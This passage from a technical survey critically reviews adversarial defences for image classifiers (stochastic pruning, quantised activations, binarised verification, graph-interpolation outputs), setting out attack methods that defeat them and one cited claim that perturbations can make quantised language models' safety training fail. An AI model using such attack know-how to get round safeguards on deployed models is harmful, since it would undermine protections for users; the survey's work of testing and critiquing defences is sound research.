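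Most of their tests used FGSM, with a gradient averaged over several random prunings. They also tried an iterative attack, which they said took much more computation and was noisier than the same attack on an ordinary network. Their best results came from combining pruning with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At perturbations of 16 and 32 steps out of 255, the combination beat adversarial training alone by 7.8 and 7.9 percentage points. At small perturbations the two performed about the same. The adversarial training was weak by later standards, since only a fifth of the training images were adversarial and their perturbations were limited to 2 steps.

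Athalye and colleagues classed this defence among those with stochastic gradients, where any single gradient reflects one random draw and may point the wrong way for the next. Their general remedy, Expectation over Transformation, uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(x)] = E[∇ₓ f(x)]

At every step, the attacker runs the randomised network several times, averages the gradients and moves the image along that average. Dhillon and colleagues had averaged gradients in the same way but mostly took only one step. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for at least 100 steps and reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

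Some winner-take-all networks combine both obstacles. A stochastic local winner-take-all layer picks each group's winner at random, favouring larger values. A convincing test has to average over these random draws as well as over small perturbations of the image, because either source of noise alone could make ordinary PGD fail.

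## Does quantising activations make a network harder to fool?

Quantising activations does not by itself make a network harder to fool, and can make it easier to fool. It hides the gradient, which has misled some researchers into reporting large gains in robustness.

A quantised activation rounds each output to one of a few levels. An n-bit activation has 2^n levels, so a binarised (1-bit) one has two. Engineers use quantised activations, usually with quantised weights, to save memory and energy on phones and other small devices. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed them as a defence.

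### Small errors become no error or a large one

In Rakin and colleagues' simplest version, each pre-activation z goes through tanh. The network then divides the result by M, the largest absolute value in the layer, and rounds it:

u = tanh(z) / M
σ(z) = 2·round((2^n − 1)(u + 1)/2) / (2^n − 1) − 1

With n = 2, the levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, and the thresholds between them are at u = −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The effect of a perturbation depends on how close u is to a threshold:

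| | u before | u after | Output before | Output after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a threshold | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Near a threshold | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

Rounding removes the shift of 0.04 in the first neuron but magnifies the same shift about 17-fold in the second. If the values of u are spread evenly, a shift of 0.04 crosses a threshold about 6% of the time, so the average change in the output is still 0.04. Rounding therefore replaces many small errors with a few large ones, which an attacker can look for.

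Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, applied 3-bit rounding in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network and compared the layer's outputs for clean and attacked images. Rounding brought the outputs closer when ε was at most about 3/255 and pushed them further apart when ε was larger. It works less well in deeper layers because the perturbation has grown by the time it reaches them.

### Training through a staircase

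A rounding function is flat except at its jumps. As *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the training loss is therefore piecewise constant in the weights, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, a surrogate gradient that applies the rounding on the forward pass and ignores it on the backward pass. Lin and colleagues' version fits on one line:

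y = z + stop_gradient(round(z) − z)

A quantised network can be trained by writing the activation as y = z + (round(z) − z) and having the software treat the part in brackets as a constant. The value of y is then round(z), but its slope with respect to z is 1. An attacker can use the same method, so anyone who trains a quantised network this way has already built the surrogate gradient needed to attack it.

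### A large gain that didn't survive a re-test

Rakin and colleagues expected rounding at every layer to stop perturbations from growing, as Zantedeschi and colleagues had expected of their cap. They also proposed a "dynamic" version that learns its thresholds during adversarial training. With 2 bits, it has three thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < t₃, and four outputs, −1, t₁, t₃ and 1.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent at ε = 0.031. They trained every network adversarially, and their PGD attack took seven steps.

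| Activation | Clean images | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, full precision | 87.6 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Fixed, 1-bit | 81.4 | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Fixed, 2-bit | 82.3 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| Fixed, 3-bit | 84.1 | 63.2 | 73.2 |
| Dynamic, 1-bit | 83.2 | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| Dynamic, 2-bit | 85.8 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Dynamic, 3-bit | 84.2 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

A gain of 31 percentage points over adversarial training alone would be unusually large, and Rakin and colleagues' own tests give reasons to doubt it. One-step FGSM did more damage than PGD to all three dynamic networks. A transfer attack from a different architecture, VGG-16, cut the 2-bit dynamic network's accuracy to 60.5% and the 1-bit network's to 49.2%. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, succeeded on 82% of images against the ReLU network and on none against the quantised ones. Rakin and colleagues counted this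 as a successful defence, but their explanation, that ZOO "fails to approximate the gradient due to the intermediate quantization function", describes gradient masking.

Lin and colleagues rebuilt the fixed 2-bit version and compared it with a network that rounds the output of ReLU6 instead of tanh. They trained all the networks with PGD and generated their transfer attacks on an adversarially trained VGG-16. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

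| Network | Clean images | White-box PGD | Transfer PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| 2-bit tanh | 81.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| 2-bit ReLU6 | 79.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 |

The tanh network was more accurate under white-box attack than under transfer attack, which is a classic sign of masking. Its robust accuracy is at most 61.6%, and may be much lower, since transfer attacks are usually weak. The ReLU6 network didn't show this sign, and it did slightly worse than the full-precision network on every measure. Lin and colleagues therefore blamed the masking mainly on tanh and concluded that simple quantisation makes robustness worse.

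### Keeping errors small enough to round away

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep perturbations in the range where rounding removes them. If each of 28 layers can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, the whole network could stretch it about 165-fold. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · Σ over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix. If WᵀW = I, the layer preserves lengths, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The penalty pushes every layer towards this condition, and β sets how strongly.

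They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255:

| Accuracy (%) | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean images | 94.8 | 42.0 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| With penalty, clean images | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| With penalty, FGSM | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

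The penalty repairs the damage that ordinary quantisation does. But most of the improvement over the original full-precision network comes from the penalty, which raises accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 49.1% without any rounding. Rounding then adds 0.7 to 2.7 points.

The results against PGD are weaker. Without adversarial training, the 1-bit version of Defensive Quantization kept only 4% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. On transferred PGD examples, it did worse than the ordinary network (50% vs. 64%). Combined with PGD adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 44% to 50%. That gain is useful if it holds up, but the attack took only ten steps. The comparison also changes the penalty and the rounding together, so it doesn't show that rounding helped.

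### Two gradient-free attacks, two answers

Researchers often run a gradient-free attack to check for masking. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, ran two such attacks and got opposite results. Their quantised networks had low-precision weights as well as activations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. Perturbation size was limited to about 0.03 for FGSM, the basic iterative method and SPSA, and was not limited for the other two attacks.

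| Attack | Uses gradients | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 89 | 79 | 87 |
| FGSM | yes | 12 | 66 | 19 |
| Basic iterative | yes | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | yes | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| SPSA | no | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO | no | 0 | 56 | 83 |

Judged by ZOO, the 2-bit network is almost invulnerable. Judged by SPSA, it has no robustness at all.

The difference lies in how the two attacks estimate a slope. ZOO nudges one pixel i up and down by a small amount h and compares the results:

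slope ≈ (g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here g is the quantity the attack is meant to reduce, and eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. In a network with rounded activations, a change this small usually crosses no threshold, so the estimate is zero. When it does cross one, the estimate becomes very large. With h = 0.001, a jump of 0.67 in g gives a slope of about 335. SPSA moves all the pixels at once in random directions and works much better on a jagged function, for much the same reason that the averaged attack works on k-WTA.

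Bernhard and colleagues confirmed that the activations were responsible. When they quantised only the weights, ZOO fooled the network on every image. Rakin and colleagues' result with ZOO is therefore not evidence of robustness.

The 1-bit network is harder to judge because no attack reduced its accuracy to zero. But the Carlini-Wagner attack has no size limit and should eventually succeed on every image, so the remaining 11% accuracy probably reflects a loss that is hard to optimise. Even if the 16% accuracy under SPSA reflects real robustness, it comes with a ten-point loss in clean accuracy.

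Rounding made transfer attacks less effective. Examples computed on a full-precision network often failed on its quantised counterpart, and the two networks' gradients were nearly at right angles. This would hinder an attacker who has only the full-precision version, but not one who can query the quantised network and run SPSA.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, make the opposite claim about language models quantised to run on local hardware. They write that attacks computed on a full-precision copy often work better against the quantised model than against an unquantised one. They also argue that rounding errors combine with a deliberate perturbation over dozens of layers, until the model gives a wrong answer or its safety training fails. They base these claims on earlier work rather than new measurements, so Bernhard and colleagues' experiments are better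 evidence on transfer, at least for small image classifiers.

### Mixing precisions and rounding the input

If attacks transfer poorly between precisions, a group of networks with different precisions might be harder to fool than any one of them. Bernhard and colleagues tried this with five networks that gave an answer only when at least four agreed. On CIFAR-10, 60% of the Carlini-Wagner examples computed on the full-precision network were rejected or harmless. They conceded that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

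EMPIR, a defence from 2020, takes a majority vote of three networks. One has full precision, another has 2-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and the third has 2-bit activations and weights. Its reported accuracy was 13.5% after 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence on their first attempt. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' class probabilities, using a surrogate gradient already in the defence's code. They had expected to need a better loss function, because the defence takes a majority vote and an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks. But the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, so they saw no need to refine it.

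Thermometer encoding applies the same idea to the input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the values 0.5 and 0.55 both become 1100. Rakin and colleagues list the encoding's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 as 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% for their own method. Athalye and colleagues had already found that thermometer encoding masks gradients.

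### Why a rounded network needs its own proof

Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks, but a proof about a full-precision network does not cover its quantised version. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives a small example in which a network must output at least 2.7. For one input, it outputs 2.745 in exact arithmetic but 2.687 when it stores numbers with 4 bits before the binary point and 6 after it.

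Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* that a network can gain or lose robustness as the number of bits rises. A proof of robustness at one precision therefore doesn't establish robustness at another. Linear relaxations, the usual tool for verifying ReLU networks, are also poorly suited to a function made of flat steps.

In theory, rounding doesn't make verification fundamentally harder. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) suggested that it might, by proving that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be much harder than verifying ReLU networks. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, traced this result to the earlier paper's language for stating properties, which allowed conditions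 on individual bits. They proved that verification at a fixed precision is NP-complete, just as it is for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. No known method is fast in every case, but a specific network may still be easy to verify.

### Exact answers for binarised networks

Binarised networks suit exact verification because they can be translated into logic. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave the first exact translation of such a network into a Boolean formula. For example, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, and weights 1, 1 and −1 might switch on when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1. This happens exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "x₃ is off" are true. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then search for an adversarial version of a given image. If it proves that none exists, the network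 is safe for that image.

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built a solver that handles such counting rules directly. They also trained networks to be easy to verify, with many weights set to zero and low thresholds for the counts. The table compares their best binarised network for each task with the best full-precision network from earlier work. Accuracy is in per cent.

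| Task | Network | Clean images | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Binarised | 96.4 | 77.6 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Full precision | 97.3 | 80.7 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Binarised | 47.4 | 30.5 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Full precision | 61.1 | 45.9 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Binarised | 35.0 | 22.6 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Full precision | 40.5 | 20.3 | 61 |

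Binarised networks are far faster to verify than real-valued ones, but they are usually less accurate. Their proved accuracy is higher only at a perturbation bound of 8/255, where both kinds of network misclassify most clean images.

Exact verification also shows how much an ordinary attack overstates robustness. Jia and Rinard trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with several surrogate slopes for the binarised activation. They ran PGD with the same surrogate as in training and then computed the true robust accuracy at 8/255.

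| Surrogate slope | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if \|z\| ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 22.8 | 11.1 |
| 1 − tanh²(z) | 25.0 | 14.7 |
| 1 − tanh²(αz), with α adjusted during training | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Same, plus training on examples from the solver | 26.4 | 22.6 |

With the first surrogate, a common choice for training binarised networks, PGD missed so many vulnerable images that it measured robustness at 22.8% when the true figure was 11.1%. Masking is therefore not limited to tanh. As with k-WTA, a weaker attack during training produced a less robust network. Jia and Rinard set α at the start of each pass through the data to the value that made PGD most successful, and this alone raised true robustness by more than five percentage points.

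### Certified training with 8-bit numbers

Networks with more levels are too large for this kind of search, so *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) uses interval bounds instead. For each neuron, the method computes the lowest and highest values that any allowed perturbation could produce. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both ends gives a valid interval for the output. In the 2-bit example, an interval for u from 0.60 to 0.70 becomes 0.33 to 1, while a wider one from 0.10 to 0.60 shrinks to the single value 0.33. Training then adjusts the weights to keep the final intervals for the correct and incorrect classes apart, using the straight-through estimator for the gradient.

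When interval analysis leaves an image undecided, Lechner and colleagues split the set of allowed inputs in two and try again. A quantised image has only finitely many possible values, so the splitting must eventually reach single images and give a definite answer. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, however, splitting made little difference. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it reduced the share of undecided images at ε = 4/255 from 19.2% to 18.5%.

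The training made a much larger difference. At 4/255, certified accuracy rose from 53% in earlier work to 95.6% on MNIST, and from 36% to 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) still cites the method as prior work on certifying quantised networks. Another obstacle to practical use is that earlier verification tools could not directly handle the rounding schemes in real deep-learning software, according to *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023).

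On CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues' method mostly failed. One network had 83.1% clean accuracy but no certified accuracy. Another, trained with stronger weight decay to keep its weights small, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at 4/255 but only 30% clean accuracy. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the limited range of 8-bit numbers. A neuron's ordinary values may fit within that range even when the ends of its interval do not. The network clips those ends to the largest or smallest available number, where the activation is flat, so the gradient becomes zero and training stalls. They suggest letting the range adapt to the intervals instead of fixing it in advance.

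## Does replacing softmax with interpolation between stored examples help?

Interpolating between stored examples probably helps much less than its inventors reported, and their attacks were too indirect to show whether it helps at all.

This approach changes the network's output function rather than its hidden layers. An ordinary network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. A final linear layer and softmax then turn the features into class probabilities, without using the training images again. Wang and Osher (2019), in *Graph Interpolating Activation Improves Both Natural and Robust Accuracies*, instead keep some training images and label a new image by how close its features are to those of the stored images. They call this output function the weighted nonlocal Laplacian (WNLL).

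Interpolation can classify well even without a network. On raw MNIST pixels it was 97.7% accurate, compared with 92.7% for softmax. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, interpolation scored 56.2% and softmax 24.7%. Their scores on CIFAR-10 were nearly equal, at 40.7% and 39.9%.

### From an energy to a set of linear equations

WNLL works on a batch of new images together with a set of stored, labelled ones. Each image is a point in feature space, and each pair of points has a link whose weight falls with distance:

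w(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/σ²)

For each class, every point gets a score u. A stored image has a fixed score of 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The other scores are the ones that minimise the Dirichlet energy:

E(u) = ½ · Σ over all pairs x, y of w(x, y)(u(x) − u(y))²

The energy is high when strongly linked points have different scores, so minimising it gives nearby points similar scores. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each unknown score is zero, which gives one linear equation for each new image x:

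Σ over y of (w(x, y) + w(y, x))(u(x) − u(y)) = 0

If the weights are symmetric, this means that u(x) is the weighted average of the other points' scores. Some of those scores are unknown too, so a computer has to solve all the equations together. (In practice the weights aren't quite symmetric, because Wang and Osher count only each point's 30 nearest neighbours and set σ to the distance to the 15th.)

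Interpolation becomes poor when only a few of the points have labels. WNLL therefore adds a second term to the left-hand side, which strengthens the links to stored images:

(|X| / |S| − 1) · Σ over stored y of w(y, x)(u(x) − u(y))

Here |X| is the total number of points and |S| is the number of stored points. Wang and Osher used 500 new images and 500 stored images at a time in their attacks, so the factor in front is 1, and a link to a stored image counts 1.5 times as much as a link to a new one.

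### A worked example

Suppose that a new image's features lie at distance 1 from a stored example of class A and distance 2 from one of class B, and that σ = 1. The link weights are e^(−1) = 0.368 and e^(−4) = 0.018, so the score for class A is

0.368 / (0.368 + 0.018) ≈ 0.95

If an attacker moves the features towards B until both distances are equal, the score falls to 0.5. Moving them any further makes the network output B.

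The extra weight makes no difference here, because it multiplies both links equally. It matters once the batch contains another new image. If the first image lies on the straight line from A to B, and a second lies between it and B, at distance 1 from each, the first image's score for A falls from 0.95 to 0.66 without the extra weight, or to 0.70 with it. With softmax, by contrast, an image's score normally doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

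The example also gives a reason to expect only a limited benefit. With one new image, two stored ones and a fixed σ, the score is the sigmoid of (d_B² − d_A²)/σ², where d_A and d_B are the new image's distances to the stored images. The difference between the squared distances is linear in the features, so in this case WNLL is the same as a linear layer followed by softmax. Any extra robustness has to come from using many stored examples, which allows more complicated class boundaries, or from the effect on training.

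### Training through a linear branch

WNLL's scores are the solution to a set of equations rather than the output of an explicit formula, and Wang and Osher considered the gradient too difficult to compute. They gave the network two output branches instead. Both receive the same features from an additional ReLU layer, the "buffer". One branch is an ordinary linear layer and the other is WNLL. Ordinary training then alternates between two stages:

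- For 400 passes through the data, it trains the whole network through the linear branch.
- For 5 passes, it computes the loss with WNLL but sends the gradient back through the linear branch, and updates only the buffer.

After two rounds, they remove the linear branch, which has served as a surrogate gradient, and classify with WNLL. They justify the surrogate on the grounds that WNLL defines a harmonic function, roughly one whose value at each point is the average of the values around it, and that a linear function is the simplest nonconstant harmonic function. They call this a heuristic and report that it works well in training.

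Finding neighbours and solving the equations takes time. In *Adversarial Defense via the Data-Dependent Activation, Total Variation Minimization, and Adversarial Training*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) timed a small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10. WNLL raised the test time from 0.657 to 14.09 seconds, about 21-fold, and nearly doubled the training time.

### Without adversarial training, the defence fails

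Wang and colleagues also attacked a larger network, ResNet56, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM at ε = 0.02, accuracy was 58.5% with WNLL and 36.9% with softmax. Under ten-step iterative FGSM, accuracy with WNLL was about 1% or less at every ε from 0.02 to 0.1.

They also report a gain of 38.9 percentage points for ResNet56 under the strongest iterative attack, using WNLL together with two other defences. Nearly all of the gain comes from those two, which are smoothing the attacked images before classifying them (total variation minimisation) and training on smoothed images as well as originals. At ε = 0.1 the combined defence scored 39.1% with WNLL and 37.9% with softmax. The attacker computed the perturbations without accounting for the smoothing.

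### With adversarial training, two papers report very different gains

Both papers then combined WNLL with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues report that replacing softmax with WNLL raised ResNet20's robust accuracy from about 46% to about 69%. Wang and Osher report a rise from 46.03% to 53.31% for the same network on the same data. The softmax accuracies match, so the papers disagree about the accuracy with WNLL.

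| | Wang and colleagues | Wang and Osher |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 with softmax | about 46% | 46.03% |
| ResNet20 with WNLL | about 69% | 53.31% |
| Attack steps | 10 | 20 |
| Step size | 8/255 | 1/255 |
| Size limit ε | up to 8/255 | 8/255 |

The step size in the first column is a poor choice because it equals the whole allowance. A colour value can only be 8 below its original value, equal to it, or 8 above, so the attack can't make finer adjustments. Wang and Osher's attack takes more and smaller steps, and the gain from WNLL falls from 23 points to 7. The two papers also trained their networks differently, so the attack may not explain the whole difference, but the smaller figure is more believable.

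Wang and Osher's gain was larger for a bigger network, WideResNet34, whose accuracy rose from 48.93% to 63.03%, more than six percentage points above the best earlier result they cite. In the journal version, they call their CIFAR-10 and MNIST results state of the art, to the best of their knowledge. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the WNLL networks' accuracy by less than a percentage point.

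### The attacks targeted the wrong output

Both papers attacked WNLL using the gradient of the linear branch, which is removed before the network is used. Their "white-box" attack is therefore really a transfer attack from a closely related model, and more steps don't help much if they go in the wrong direction. The attack also gives the defence an advantage, because adversarial training had used the same gradient to generate its training images.

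The two-example case shows how much this can matter when A is at (0, 0), B is at (3, 0) and the new image is at (1, 0). WNLL's score depends only on the first coordinate, so an attacker who can move the features by 0.5 should move them straight towards B, which lowers the score to 0.5, the decision boundary. If the linear branch has learned to rely equally on both coordinates, its gradient points diagonally. A move of 0.5 in that direction only lowers the score to 0.71, so the attack fails.

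In a real network the two branches share features and learn the same task, so their gradients should be more alike than in a bad case like this. Wang and colleagues point out that the linear branch's gradient was good enough to defeat the networks without adversarial training. That is a fair point, but those networks are easy to fool. An attack using a rough gradient can succeed against them and still miss many of the weaknesses of an adversarially trained network.

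Wang and Osher's transfer attacks add to the doubt. They computed adversarial examples on the softmax version of each network and tried them on the WNLL version. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Attack | Softmax, white-box | WNLL, white-box | WNLL, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | FGSM | 50.9 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| ResNet20 | Iterative, 20 steps | 46.0 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
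| ResNet20 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| ResNet56 | FGSM | 55.1 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| ResNet56 | Iterative, 20 steps | 51.0 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| ResNet56 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 70.5 |
| WideResNet34 | FGSM | 51.9 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| WideResNet34 | Iterative, 20 steps | 48.9 | 63.0 | 67.1 |
| WideResNet34 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 81.2 |

Two of the three transfer attacks shown here were slightly more effective than the white-box ones against ResNet56, and two were practically level with them against ResNet20, although Wang and Osher write that the transfer attacks were less effective. Transfer attacks that do as well as white-box ones are a familiar warning sign. The same sign appears in Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet56 without adversarial training, where transferred FGSM examples reduced accuracy more than white-box ones from ε = 0.04 upwards (39.3%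 accuracy against 42.3% at ε = 0.06). The differences are small, but one would expect them if the white-box attack was itself a kind of transfer attack.

Neither paper tested WNLL with an attack through its own equations or with a gradient-free attack such as SPSA, so the 7-point and 14-point gains are best treated as upper limits.

### Exact gradients: the Graph Learning Layer

Brown, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GLL*, derived exact gradients for a family of graph-based outputs that includes WNLL. Andrea Bertozzi worked on both this paper and the 2020 one. The Graph Learning Layer, or GLL, replaces the last linear layer and softmax. In the experiments, it uses the plain Dirichlet energy, without WNLL's extra weight.

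The difficulty is that changing one link weight changes every unknown score. Brown and colleagues get around this with the adjoint method, which needs only one more set of equations, of the same form as the first:

Σ over y of w(x, y)(v(x) − v(y)) = ∂L/∂u(x) for each new image x, with v = 0 at every stored image

The solution v then gives the gradient for every link at once:

∂L/∂w(x, y) = −(u(x) − u(y))(v(x) − v(y))

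If the loss in the worked example is L = −ln u(x), where u(x) = 0.953 is the score for the correct class, A, then ∂L/∂u = −1.05 and v(x) = −1.05/0.386 = −2.72. The gradient of the loss is −0.13 with respect to the link to A and 2.59 with respect to the link to B, so strengthening the link to B raises the loss about 20 times as fast as weakening the link to A by the same amount. Applying the chain rule through the distances then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.

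Brown and colleagues compared the three outputs on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18 network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ε = 0.05 for FGSM and the iterative attack.

| Training | Output | Clean images | FGSM | Iterative | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 95.0 | 50.8 | 8.2 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary | WNLL | 94.9 | 41.8 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Ordinary | GLL | 94.3 | 59.1 | 54.4 | 77.2 |
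| Adversarial | Softmax | 91.3 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | WNLL | 90.7 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial | GLL | 90.6 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 78.1 |

The results with adversarial training weaken the case for WNLL. Its lead over softmax under the iterative attack is only 0.6 points, and it does far worse than softmax under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, it kept a lead of about three points under the iterative attack. The attacks on WNLL used a linear layer's gradient, so a better attack could only lower its figures.

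GLL looks much stronger, but the attacks used to test it were weak even against softmax. A Carlini-Wagner attack normally fools an ordinary network on every image, yet here the softmax network still classified 53% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 97% on MNIST. The attack ran for only 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST, with a small learning rate, so it could not change an image very much. The iterative attack at ε = 0.05 took just five steps. Brown and colleagues also rescaled the images to a standard deviation of 1. If ε applies to the rescaled values, 0.05 corresponds to only about 3/255 on the usual scale, which would explain why adversarially trained softmax kept 71% accuracy.

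GLL's behaviour under repeated attack steps is also suspicious. With ordinary training, going from one step to five cut softmax's accuracy from 51% to 8%, but GLL's only from 59% to 54%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the exact gradients may "trap" images among neighbours of the same class, which could make GLL more robust. But this trapping may only be a sign of gradient masking.

An attack could get trapped because the gradient formula contains the factor u(x) − u(y), which is zero when two linked points have the same score. If an image's part of the graph contains stored examples of only one class, every score in it is exactly 1 or 0 and the gradient vanishes. An example of another class may lie just beyond the last neighbour on the neighbour list, but the gradient doesn't reflect it because Brown and colleagues treat the lists as fixed when they differentiate. The exact gradient can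 therefore omit the effect of a change of neighbours, much as the gradient of k-winners-take-all omits the effect of a change of winners.

Running the Carlini-Wagner attack on probabilities also weakened it. Brown and colleagues did this because a graph output has no logits, but the logarithm of the ratio of two scores would be a reasonable substitute. In the worked example, it is ln(0.953/0.047) = 3, which equals the difference between the squared distances.

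Brown and colleagues conclude that exact gradients make a network more robust than approximate ones. Their comparison can't establish this because it changes the gradients used in both training and the attack. After ordinary training, GLL with exact gradients kept 54% accuracy under the iterative attack, and WNLL with a linear layer's gradients kept 8%. GLL may be more robust, or the linear layer may give the attacker a better gradient. Attacking GLL through a linear layer trained on the same features would help separate the two explanations.

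The evidence for GLL's benefits is stronger on clean images. With only 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, GLL lowered ResNet-18's error rate from 30.3% to 25.1%, while WNLL lowered it to 28.8%.

### What an attacker could do instead

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are the closest relatives of these outputs. They label an image by a vote among the stored examples nearest to it, and a deep version measures the distances between features. The vote changes only when one neighbour replaces another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker doesn't need that gradient, though. It is enough to choose a stored example t from another class and move the image's features towards it:

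minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖² over all allowed δ

Here f is the part of the network that computes the features, and it has an ordinary gradient. The same attack would work on WNLL and GLL without differentiating through the graph, and trying several choices of t would make it stronger. The attack targets closeness to stored examples, which these outputs depend on.

Thorpe and Wang (2021), in *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs*, tested a simpler version of this attack without a neural network. They compared nearest-neighbour voting with graph interpolation, which they call Laplace learning, on three small two-class tasks, including telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. Their direct attack moves a point by a distance r along the line through the nearest stored example of the other class. (The printed formula moves it away from that example, probably because of a sign error.)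 A second white-box attack used the gradient of a stand-in classifier.

Graph interpolation was more accurate than voting in every white-box comparison, and its lead grew with r. This suggests that interpolation is the better of the two ways to use stored examples, but not that it is better than softmax. Thorpe and Wang took their attacks from earlier work on nearest-neighbour voting, so the comparison may favour interpolation.

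### What the certificate covers

Thorpe and Wang also proved the first robustness guarantee for Laplace learning. It concerns N random points in d dimensions, a share β of which have labels. Points have links if they are within roughly a distance h of each other. If an attacker moves each point by at most

r = c · √β · h

in ℓ2 distance, then no score changes by more than

δ = C · (h/√β) · ln(√β/h)

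with probability at least 1 − C·N·e^(−cNβh^d). The letters c and C stand for constants that don't depend on N. The idea of the proof is that such small moves leave the points looking almost like a fresh random sample. Interpolation on a large random sample comes close to the true labels, so the scores before and after the attack must be close to each other. For a fixed h, the permitted r grows with the square root of the labelled share.

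Thorpe and Wang's guarantee applies to typical data, not to individual images as certified accuracy does, and its constants are unknown. Thorpe and Wang estimated c and C by a grid search on a fifth of the labelled examples, so the values of r they tested are partly empirical. The guarantee also excludes points near the edge of the data and, when the scores are turned into class labels, points near the boundary between classes.

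They suggest that the theorem may explain why WNLL makes deep networks more robust. The theorem limits how far the points in the graph move, and for WNLL those points are features. A small change to the pixels can move the features a long way, so the explanation would also need at least a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Dimension is the other obstacle. For the probability to be useful, Nβh^d has to be larger than about ln N. ResNet56 has 64 features (d = 64), and Wang and Osher's batches had 1,000 points, half of them labelled (β = 0.5). If the unknown constants are taken to be 1, h must be at least 0.94, so h² must be at least 0.87. But the theorem also requires h² to be no larger than β. Real features may lie on a much lower-dimensional surface, which would make the numbers more favourable, but the theorem assumes that the data fill all 64 dimensions.

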